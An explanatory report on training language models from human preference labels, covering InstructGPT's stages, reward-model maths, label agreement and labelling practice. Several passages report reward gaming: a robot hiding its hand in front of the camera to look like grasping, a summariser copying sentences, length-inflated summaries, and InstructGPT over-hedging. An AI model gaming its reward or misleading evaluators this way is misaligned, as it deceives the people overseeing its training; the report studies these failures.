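# Training language models on human preferences: how label quality and the combining of preferences shape behaviour

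## How a language model is trained on human preferences

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. A labeller, who may be a person or, as is now common, another AI system, reads two responses the model produced for the same prompt and picks one. The recorded choice is called a preference label. Training then makes responses like the chosen ones more probable. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to train deep neural networks to control simulated robots and play video games. In January 2022, OpenAI applied it to a general-purpose language model under the name InstructGPT. Laboratories still use RLHF in 2026, though they now also rely heavily on other kinds of training.

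### What pretraining leaves undone

A language model starts out as a base model, a neural network pretrained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It gains a great deal of knowledge this way, but it does not learn to answer people. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a base model that is shown a quiz question and may well continue with another, "What is the capital of Italy?", because quiz questions usually appear in lists in its training text.

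GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, was trained to predict the next word of internet text. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that this is a different task from doing what a user wants. In its example, GPT-3 was asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences and responded with more requests of the same kind: explain gravity to a six-year-old, then relativity, the big bang and evolution. That is a reasonable guess at the text of a webpage where such a prompt might appear, and Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, described the problem similarly in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). InstructGPT's response to the same prompt began "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

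The most direct fix is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good responses to thousands of prompts and the model trains to imitate them. This is enough to make a model answer a prompt instead of continuing it. But people have to write every example, and the examples don't directly show which of two passable responses is better.

Another approach is to write a scoring formula and use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to raise the score. This works if a formula exists, but nobody knows how to write one that gives a high score to a good explanation of the Moon landing and a low score to one that is wrong or too hard for a child to follow. Even physical tasks are hard to capture in a formula, because people can recognise a good backflip without being able to specify exactly what makes it good. For OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers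 spent two hours writing a formula to make a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip, multiplying its backward rotation by a term based on its height and other details of its motion. The robot did flip, but less elegantly than one that learned from people's comparisons.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. Comparisons also worked much better for training on their robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. On Atari games, where they had clipped the rewards, neither format was consistently better.

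### One prompt through the three stages

The standard procedure comes from the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still presents the same sequence of steps as the usual one. The Moon landing prompt can illustrate these steps, with invented responses but the real procedure and numbers.

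In the first stage, a labeller reads the prompt and writes a response by hand, perhaps three plain sentences about people who flew to the Moon in a rocket, walked around and came home. OpenAI collected these demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting SFT model is the starting point for the later stages. A frozen copy of it serves as the reference model, which is used in later training to measure how far the model has moved.

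The SFT model next produces several responses to the Moon prompt, and a labeller ranks them from best to worst. Suppose one is accurate but full of orbital mechanics, one is short and correct, one falsely says the astronauts found cheese, and one is correct but a page long. Ranking these four responses gives six pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response. OpenAI showed its labellers between four and nine responses at a time, and nine give 36 pairs. Its comparison dataset covered 33,000 prompts.

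A second network, the reward model, then trains on the pairs. OpenAI made it from an SFT model by removing the final layer, so that it outputs a single numerical score for a prompt and response instead of text. Training pushes the score of the chosen response above that of the rejected one. This relies on the assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every response the language model tries out, far more than any team could read, so the reward model scores them in place of the labellers. It also picks up the labellers' habits if they are regular enough for a network to learn.

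The third stage uses the Moon prompt again, this time with no human involved. The model being trained is now called the policy, a reinforcement learning term that here means a probability distribution over responses. The policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and the optimiser makes high-scoring responses more probable. The optimiser is the algorithm that turns scores into changes in the policy, in this case proximal policy optimisation (PPO). OpenAI used 31,000 unlabelled prompts for this stage.

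This last step is risky on its own because the reward model has learned from the kind of text that labellers compared, and its scores for very different text may mean little. If warm, simple wording tended to win in prompts about children, enough training against the score could in principle produce a paragraph of delighted exclamations that says almost nothing about the Moon. OpenAI therefore subtracted a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it grows as the policy's distribution moves away from the reference model's. The calculation compares each token's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model. A response that the reference model would almost never produce then needs a very high score to offset the penalty.

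As a side effect, the policy got worse at some public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax". A stronger KL penalty did not fully reverse the loss. Mixing some of the original pretraining text back into the third stage worked better, though performance on translation and some of the reading tests still lagged behind GPT-3's.

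Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt 71% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to the 175-billion SFT model about 73% of the time. This comparison matters most here because it shows what preference labels added to demonstrations. The judges came from the same team whose preferences had trained the model, which could have biased the results, but labellers who had produced no training data favoured InstructGPT over GPT-3 at about the same rate.

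These stages took little computing compared with pretraining. At the largest model size, the third stage took 60 petaflop/s-days, while pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640. OpenAI suggested on those grounds that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities that the model already had but that were hard to draw out by prompting alone.

It also brought out an unwanted habit of hedging. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT responded that there was no way to predict it accurately and discussed the cannonball's size, weight and density. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the labelling instructions caused this. The instructions told labellers to reward epistemic humility, so labellers may have favoured responses that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference. They wrote that the effect of different instructions needed further study.

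### The experiments of 2017

The second and third stages come from work by Christiano and colleagues that did not involve language. Their agents controlled simulated robots or played Atari games. While an agent practised, a person watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and either marked one as better, called them equal, or declined to compare them. A network fitted a reward to these judgements, the agent trained on that reward, and its new behaviour supplied new clips. The contractors who did most of the labelling worked from a task description of one or two sentences and took three to five seconds per pair. To allow for mistakes, the researchers assumed that a person responds at random one time in ten, however clear the difference between the clips.

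To test this method, the researchers used tasks that have a true reward and hid it from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human labels did nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. The researchers also tried synthetic labels, which software computed from the true reward, so they contained no mistakes. With 1,400 of these, the agent did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads up to success. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on a task with a four-legged robot. There they were clearly better, apparently because the contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The results with human labels are weaker evidence than they seem, because each came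 from a single run and one of the authors labelled two of the eight tasks.

The Atari games were harder, though with 5,500 human labels the agents learned a good deal on most of the seven. They never got past the first level of Qbert, and the researchers thought this might be because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. On the driving game Enduro, the agent outperformed one trained on the game's own score with a similar algorithm, because the labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, which the score does not.

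The backflip was a different kind of test because the task came with no reward function. Christiano and colleagues gave 900 comparisons in under an hour, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and do it again. According to OpenAI, this also took about 70 hours of simulated practice. Even then, labels were a significant cost. For the Atari runs, Christiano and colleagues estimated that computing cost about $25 and 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

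One of Christiano and colleagues' side experiments has turned out to matter a lot for language models. They collected all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies became very long. Early clips come from an agent that can hardly play, so they presumably show plenty of missed balls and very few points won. The reward fitted to them captured part of the real goal, and the agent pursued that part. The labels were synthetic, so they were all correct. The problem was that they described behaviour the agent no longer showed. The researchers concluded that human feedback has to continue alongside the training.

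InstructGPT followed that advice only partly, since most of its comparisons came from SFT models and only some from policies already being trained with reinforcement learning. The KL penalty partly compensates by keeping the policy's outputs close to the text that labellers compared.

Labels can also be wrong because labellers misjudge what they see. OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera. Labellers rewarded this because it looked like grasping. Adding thick white lines to the scene made depth easier to judge and solved this particular problem.

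OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* applied preference training to summarisation, a step between the earlier work with robots and InstructGPT. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on preferences outperformed one with 12 billion trained only to imitate human-written summaries. The labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, so the models' summaries grew to the maximum length allowed.

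### Preference training in 2026

InstructGPT's reward came only from preference labels. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has since added a second source, a program that checks the outcome, such as whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls RLVR the dominant approach for building reasoning models and agents, and some training runs now use no preference labels. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), for instance, training on software tasks raised an NVIDIA model's score on a programming benchmark from 86.9% to 92.1% with no supervised stage and no KL penalty.

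Preference training is still used for qualities that no program can check. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes verifiable rewards as the primary stage of reinforcement learning, with RLHF at the end to improve instruction-following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. For the larger model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the company trained more than ten specialist models and then distilled them into one. It trained the chat specialist with several rounds of RLHF. It also mixed some RLHF into the training of the specialist for instruction-following and factuality, to keep that model's behaviour from collapsing into whatever the automatic checks rewarded. The two kinds of training can also interfere with each other. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that one version of the RLHF stage damaged instruction-following so badly that the gains from the earlier stage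 of training on verifiable rewards could not be fully recovered.

Recent models still depend on human labels, though often indirectly. The RLHF data for Nemotron-Cascade 2 includes HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset, and votes from a public site where users compare chatbots. These labels influence the policy through a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about responses before scoring them. Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the material for Gemini's later training. DeepSeek has moved furthest from the 2022 method. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company dropped the conventional reward model, which outputs a single score and needs many labels. The policy itself now judges responses, using written rubrics and what the report describes as a minimal set of human annotations. This reduces the number of labels, but it doesn't obviously make their quality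 less important, because a judge that generalises from few human judgements depends more on each one.

### Two questions about the labels

In a section titled "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues explain that InstructGPT's preferences came from about 40 contractors, who followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers and compared responses to prompts from OpenAI's customers. When two contractors judged the same comparison, they chose the same response about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreements must have been mistakes by contractors who were tired, rushed or lacked the knowledge to judge, and others must have arisen because contractors read both responses carefully and wanted different things. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labelled only once, so no one could use the training data to distinguish mistakes from differences in preference. OpenAI trained the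 reward model on all of these labels to give each response a single score.

The slips raise the question of how good the labels are and how much of their error ends up in the trained model. Better labelling would not settle the question raised by the honest disagreements, which is how training combines the labels of people who want different things and whose preferences the resulting model follows.

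## What a preference label says, and what the reward model assumes

A preference label records only that a labeller, working under certain instructions, picked one response over another on one occasion. It doesn't normally include the labeller's reasons or how close the decision was.

The instructions determine which question the labeller is answering. In *Aya Model* (2024), a report on a multilingual language model, labellers were asked which of two responses better followed a set of guidelines, and they could also answer "Both good" or "Both bad". A chosen-and-rejected pair can't record either of those answers. The reward model trains on the chosen response in the same way whether it was excellent or just the less bad of two failures.

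### Five judgements of the same advice

Suppose a user writes that their chest has felt tight all week when they climb stairs, and asks whether stress could be the cause. Response A warmly explains how stress can tighten the chest, then offers a breathing exercise. Everything in it is true. Response B says stress is a possible cause but adds that tightness during exertion can be a sign of heart disease, and that the user should see a doctor soon. A labeller with no medical training picks A because it is kinder and more direct, so the preference label is A over B.

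If asked to rate the responses separately, the same labeller might have given both six out of seven, since neither has an obvious fault when read alone. A judgement against a written standard could favour B, because if the standard requires health advice to mention warning signs, A fails however much the labeller likes it. The user's later approval depends on when somebody asks, because the user may be grateful for A that evening and furious after a diagnosis. Which response is better for the user depends on whether the user has heart disease, which neither the user nor the labeller knows. B is far better if they do, but if they were only stressed, it means a worried week and an unnecessary appointment.

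In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a related distinction among the "elicited preferences" a training method collects, what people want for their own benefit, and what they judge best when they also weigh moral and social considerations. In their example, most users say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted short stories. Those answers may be a fair guide to the users' immediate welfare, but they don't account for the law or the copyright holders.

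A label may also record no real preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of research showing that people often answer survey questions on which they have no settled opinion. Labellers can also understand the question differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. When the researchers removed the least consistent labellers, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The verdicts therefore depend heavily on which labellers are included, though this doesn't show that the remaining labellers were right. The researchers accept that people probably do have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

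### How labels become scores

The Bradley–Terry model has an exact formula for turning a difference in scores into a chance of winning. If responses A and B to the same prompt have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 2. The difference is 1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. With no difference the chance is 50%, and with a difference of 2 it is 88%. Christiano and colleagues compared the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

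The formula also follows from a simple model of how a labeller chooses. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes a labeller who has a fixed score for each response, adds random noise to each score, and picks the response with the higher total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell curve, the labeller's choice probabilities match the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

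A 73% chance of winning implies a lower agreement rate than the 73% among InstructGPT's labellers. If two labellers each independently pick A 73% of the time, both pick A in 53% of cases and both pick B in 7%, so they agree about 61% of the time. Agreement of 73% would require a score difference of about 1.65, assuming the difference was the same for every pair of responses.

Training adjusts the scores to make the collected labels as probable as possible. The loss for one label is

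$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{chosen beats rejected})$$

This comes to 0.31 if the chosen response already scores 1 higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if the chosen response scores 1 lower. Each training step adjusts the two scores in proportion to the probability the reward model gave to the opposite choice, so the adjustment is nearly three times as large in the last case (73%) as in the first (27%). The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to differences in score.

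The size of a score difference therefore depends on how much labellers disagree. If 73 out of 100 labellers pick A, the loss is lowest when A scores about 1 higher. If all 100 pick A, no finite difference is best, because widening it always lowers the loss. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that error-free labels have this effect on any reward model whose scores can grow without limit. In practice, the network's limits and the length of training stop the growth, so a large difference may partly reflect the training settings.

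### Why scores from different prompts are hard to compare

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. The added amount can also vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose a response about the Moon landing scores 4 and one about chest pain scores 2. This doesn't mean the Moon response is better, because no labeller compared the two, and adding 5 to every chest-pain score would fit the labels equally well. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread, partly because the labels didn't determine that average.

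A reward model uses a single network to score responses to every prompt, so its scores will still look comparable across prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that comparisons are meaningful only between items or features that are connected by similar comparisons in the training data. For example, if labellers compare poems only with other poems, their labels can't establish whether a good poem should score higher than a good legal summary.

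This is mostly harmless when training the policy, which chooses among responses to a given prompt. Adding the same amount to all their scores doesn't change which policy is best, even with a KL penalty. It can do harm if a developer uses one cut-off for every prompt. For instance, discarding all training examples that score below 3 could remove good responses to prompts whose scores happen to be low.

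### Four assumptions and their hard cases

**Every response has a place on a single scale.** In the chest example, the reward model has to reduce accuracy, warmth and completeness to one number, and the label doesn't show which of them decided the choice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the reward model must therefore rely on patterns across similar examples, and tends to pick up surface features. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) used about 5,000 comparisons to estimate what drives human choices between long explanatory responses. Coherence and completeness were the best predictors, and factuality had only a moderate influence. Automatic tools scored these qualities, so the weaker result for factuality may be partly because it is hard to measure.

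Sometimes there may be no common scale for comparing two options. Tan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a materially secure country with no political freedom. A person might prefer neither without thinking them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly cheaper flight to one of them would be enough to decide the choice, and it plainly isn't. Christiano and colleagues excluded pairs that people declined to compare from the data, but the fitted reward still ranks such pairs.

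**The reward model assumes that preferences contain no cycles.** Suppose one labeller ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each labeller is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. Dong and colleagues use the same proportions to show that no set of scores can fit. A two-thirds chance of winning requires a score difference of about 0.69, so A must be 0.69 above B, and B 0.69 above C. That puts C 1.39 below A, but C must also be 0.69 above A to match the labels. The reward model fits these labels best by giving all three responses the same score, which predicts a 50% chance of winning in every comparison.

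One person can also produce a cycle, for example by always picking whichever option is better on two out of three qualities. This seems fairly rare. In *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 94 students compared their own motives in pairs. About 60% produced no cycles, and the average rate of violations was 4%. Comparing one's own motives is probably easier than comparing two long responses.

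Cycles also occur in AI feedback. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) identifies a key cause as position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Showing each pair in both orders helped with the stronger AI judges. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers another explanation, that one model's choices can mix several orderings, each consistent on its own, so that a single AI labeller behaves rather like the three people above.

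**Errors become rare as the difference grows.** At a score difference of 5, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the worse response less than a 1% chance of winning. But people sometimes click the wrong button even on easy comparisons. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random. Half of those would be right by chance, so the assumption in effect capped the better clip's chance of winning at 95%. It also limits the effect of a single mistake. If a labeller picks the worse response at a difference of 5, the loss is about 5 without the adjustment and about 2.9 with it.

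The adjustment doesn't help when labellers' errors consistently favour one kind of response, because a reward model can learn those errors as if they were preferences. For example, if labellers can't tell that a confident response is false, making it sound more confident may win it more votes while making it more dangerous.

**Labellers are interchangeable.** The formula has a score for each response but no term for the labeller. If A beats B 73% of the time, every labeller might mildly prefer A, or 73% of them might always prefer A while the rest always prefer B. The reward model would fit a score difference of 1 in both cases. According to the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise labels alone can't identify the types of labeller in a mixed group, and rankings of three or more responses are needed. When training combines the preferences of people who disagree, the fitted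 scores may not represent anyone's view.

### Comparisons or ratings

People who rate responses on a numerical scale have to decide what each number means and keep to it. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people rated responses from one to seven, and about 80% of the responses got more than four. Many got a seven, so their ratings can't show whether one is better than another. Comparing responses directly avoids this problem and also works for prompts where an absolute score would mean little, such as a request for a poem in the style of Shakespeare.

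Whether people rate responses or compare them directly affects which response they prefer. Bansal and colleagues collected ratings and comparisons of the same pairs separately, and the two disagreed in 58% of 500 cases judged by people. That figure includes cases where the ratings tied but the comparison produced a winner, so it doesn't mean that people reversed their preference more than half the time. The disagreements were concentrated among responses that people saw as close in quality. Still, in some cases people rated the denser response higher but preferred the more accurate one when comparing the two directly.

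Later work found an advantage to having AI judges rate responses individually instead of comparing them. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether irrelevant features that a judge favoured could change its verdict. These features changed about 35% of comparisons but only 9% of absolute scores. Putting two responses side by side makes small differences easier to see, presumably including irrelevant ones.

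Comparisons also don't record how much better one response is than the other. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which two models are tested on three prompts. The first model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. The second makes small improvements on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first does far more good.

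The Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of an improvement from how often people choose it. But nearly everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over the same response with one, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so the formula assigns the two improvements the same importance. Most datasets also contain only one label for each pair, so there is no frequency to observe.

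Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the most preferred model from comparisons alone. Two developers could rank the responses to every prompt identically but care about different prompts. Their labels would be the same, so any method would produce the same model for both. If the available models force a trade-off between those prompts, it would be the wrong model for at least one of them. The theorem doesn't show that comparisons usually lead to bad models.

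As a remedy, they asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. The labellers reported that this took only 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on ordinary comparisons. Some advantage was expected, since only the first model had seen payment data. The payments were also hypothetical. Still, the result shows that people can express how strongly they prefer a response consistently enough for a model to learn from it.

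### Are preferences the right target?

Tan and colleagues object to the idea that an AI system is aligned when it satisfies people's preferences, so more informative labels would not answer their objection. They start from the premise that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. One labeller may pick response A because it would comfort a frightened user, and another because it is easy to read. Their labels are identical, but the labellers may want different things from the model on the next prompt. A system that learns what people chose but not why is therefore unlikely to extend their preferences in ways they would endorse.

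They add that preferences can have gaps. Someone may not have formed a preference between poverty and political freedom, for example, but a system that maximises a single score would still favour one option and might steer the person towards it. Preferences also change over time, and people can adapt to oppressive or addictive circumstances. When someone's present and future wishes conflict, choosing which the system should serve requires a further principle.

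The standard theory of rational choice cannot supply that principle either. Expected utility theory requires preferences to be consistent in certain ways but places almost no limits on their content, so a consistent wish to hurt somebody satisfies it. Tan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should instead meet standards that suit their social role and that the people affected would negotiate. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant, who respects the user's values, leaves hard choices to the user and may refuse to harm others.

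A defender of preferences could answer that the relevant ones are those people would have if they were better informed. This works for the chest example, since a user who knew about the possible heart disease would want response B. Tan and colleagues accept this answer where people are simply learning facts, but not where their values change. They also accept that a single score can be adequate for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people readily trade one value against another. Their argument therefore applies most strongly to assistants that serve someone across many contexts for years. Their alternative also has a problem, because the people negotiating a standard will have conflicting preferences about what it should be.

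The argument is also compatible with using preference labels, as Tan and colleagues point out. Labellers for models like InstructGPT mostly judge whether a response is helpful, truthful or harmless, and don't report what they would want as users. Their labels can then be evidence about a standard without being the standard. In the chest example, the label for A would be mistaken evidence about which response is better medical advice.

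Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, shows that this reading has practical consequences and doesn't fit every label. If labellers are there to extend the developer's own judgement, the developer can overrule them whenever it disagrees. If they provide evidence about medical safety, the developer should recruit people with medical knowledge and take their disagreements with its own view seriously. Labellers might also have some authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the model behaves. They would then need to be a representative sample, and low agreement among them would not indicate poor work. When the instructions only ask which response people prefer, there may be no independently correct answer for their labels to be evidence of.

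Treating labels as evidence also requires an explanation of how they can be wrong. The Bradley–Terry model allows for mistakes in a limited way, by assuming that they are random and become rarer as the difference in quality grows. If most labellers prefer the reassuring response about chest pain, the reward model will learn to give it the higher score, and this will lower the loss.

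## How labels are collected and how their quality is measured

A reward model learns whatever labellers tend to choose, so a developer needs to know how good those choices are. The usual check is to give two people the same comparison and see whether they pick the same response. This check is inexpensive, but it measures only agreement among labellers. People also use "label quality" to mean that the labels match what the people who set the task wanted, or that the labels are correct.

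Suppose a user asks why summers are warmer than winters. Response A says that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer. Response B says that the Earth's axis is tilted, so summer sunlight arrives more directly and for more hours a day. Five labellers all choose A because it is short and makes intuitive sense. They agree perfectly, but A is wrong because the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, during the northern winter. If the researcher who wrote the instructions has the same misconception, the labels will also match the researcher's judgement, and only someone who looks up the answer will find the mistake.

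### What agreement rates measure

Two people who click at random will agree half the time when choosing between two responses, and a quarter of the time when choosing among four. Researchers therefore often report a statistic called kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa is 0 when labellers agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts compared AI-written research reports, and three of them judged each of the 5,651 pairs. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, a kappa of 0.43, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts, presumably because legal claims are easier to check than questions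 of taste.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. If two judges each called 90% of answers faithful at random, they would still agree 82% of the time. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four AI judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether a legal answer was faithful, yet kappa was lower for faithfulness than for the other qualities they judged. When the researchers rebuilt the preference labels from the judges' independent verdicts, 91.7% of pairs kept the same chosen response and only 1.2% reversed. The choice of AI judge therefore made little difference to the labels, but the labels could still be wrong if the judges shared the same mistakes.

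People also sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. This rose to 73.9% when they had originally called one response much better, and fell to 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests that some of the disagreement between labellers comes from individuals being inconsistent when the choice is close.

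The rate at which labellers agree with each other isn't a strict ceiling on how well a model can predict their labels, though some papers, such as *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, treat it as one. In the earlier example, two labellers who each pick the better response 73% of the time agree only about 61% of the time, but a model that always picked the better response would match either of them 73% of the time.

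### The summariser that learned to copy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers working through Scale AI read each text and picked the best of four summaries. They were instructed to favour summaries that were useful, accurate and clear on their own, and to penalise summaries containing information that did not appear in the text.

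After training on 60,000 comparisons, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, though it had learned to skip greetings and other preamble. Labellers preferred its output to the datasets' human-written reference summaries 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. But on both datasets, they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the original text to the model's output.

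These labels were defensible under the written instructions, which did not tell labellers to penalise copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each of two models. Their model was accurate in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries, while a model trained to imitate the reference summaries was accurate in 8 and 19. But the researchers had wanted summaries that put the main points in new words. They suspected that some labellers preferred copied sentences because it is much quicker to see that a sentence appears in the article than to check whether a paraphrase is true.

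Scale's quality control was poorly suited to catching this. Scale mixed in test questions on which several trusted labellers had already agreed, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. This method catches people who click at random, but it would miss a shortcut that the trusted labellers also use. The test questions also used text from the original model, so they looked less and less like the real work as the policy changed. The researchers collected labels continuously while the policy trained, so by the time they identified a poor labeller, some of that person's labels had already been used to train the reward model.

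The paper gives two sets of figures for how often its authors agreed with the labellers. The main text gives 38% for cheerful story continuations and 46% for Reddit summaries. A table in the appendix gives 44% and 38%, and lists 38% and 46% as the rates of agreement between two labellers, so the main text probably took its numbers from the wrong row. In both sets, the authors agreed with the labellers much less often than with each other, which was about 60% of the time. If the table is right, labellers agreed with one another on Reddit summaries more often than they agreed with the authors. This could be because the labellers shared a standard that the authors did not hold, but the authors' figure has a margin of five points, so the gap is weak evidence.

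Low agreement between labellers did not always prevent training from working. Two labellers agreed on the most cheerful continuation only 38% of the time, yet people preferred a model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original well over 80% of the time. For summaries, more labels did not reliably help. On Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 comparisons beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, though Ziegler and colleagues warn that these results are noisy. They concluded that data quality was probably the limiting factor.

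The labellers also had no way to raise an alarm. One night, a bug reversed the sign of the reward while a model was training to write cheerful text. The labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and they kept doing so as the model learned to write only such text. The researchers were asleep and found out after training had finished.

### Closer contact with labellers

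The following year, many of the same researchers tried again on Reddit posts with a much more hands-on process, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers first made many comparisons themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few labellers, and only then wrote instructions for everyone else. New labellers went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were too slow or disagreed with the researchers too often were dropped.

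OpenAI hired about 80 contractors to compare summaries of posts and paid them by the hour, which reduced the incentive to rush. Before reading a post, labellers wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare labellers and show them where they differed. Labellers could ask questions in a chat room, and the researchers held office hours and occasional video calls.

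Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the difference doesn't show that labellers were more reliable. Both figures come from comparisons between summaries written by one supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters. Across the whole training set, labellers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time. Researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, so many of their disagreements came from one of them missing something or weighing it differently. Some researchers may also have given way during the discussion.

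The 2019 labellers chose among four summaries and the 2020 labellers between two, so the raw rates are not comparable. The table therefore adds kappa in brackets, calculated for this report from the published rates on Reddit summaries. The 2019 figures come from the appendix of the 2019 paper.

| Who judged the same summaries | 2019, best of four | 2020, better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Two labellers | 46% (0.28) | 69% (0.37) |
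| A labeller and a researcher | 38% (0.17) | 77% (0.54) |
| Two researchers | 61% (0.48) | 73% (0.46) |

Agreement between labellers and researchers roughly tripled. Researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both years, which suggests the task had not become much easier. This is good evidence that training brought labellers closer to what the researchers wanted, even though the summaries came from different models and the 2019 sample was only 100 comparisons.

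The resulting model, mentioned earlier, beat the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times its size.

### How much of the improvement came from the labels

These results cannot be credited to the labelling alone, because the researchers changed several things at once. The models were larger and came from the GPT-3 family. The researchers collected labels in large batches, which gave them time to check quality before training. They also used a separate value network in PPO to predict how much reward a response will earn. The 2019 version used one network for both this prediction and the policy, and in a direct test the separate version reached clearly higher reward.

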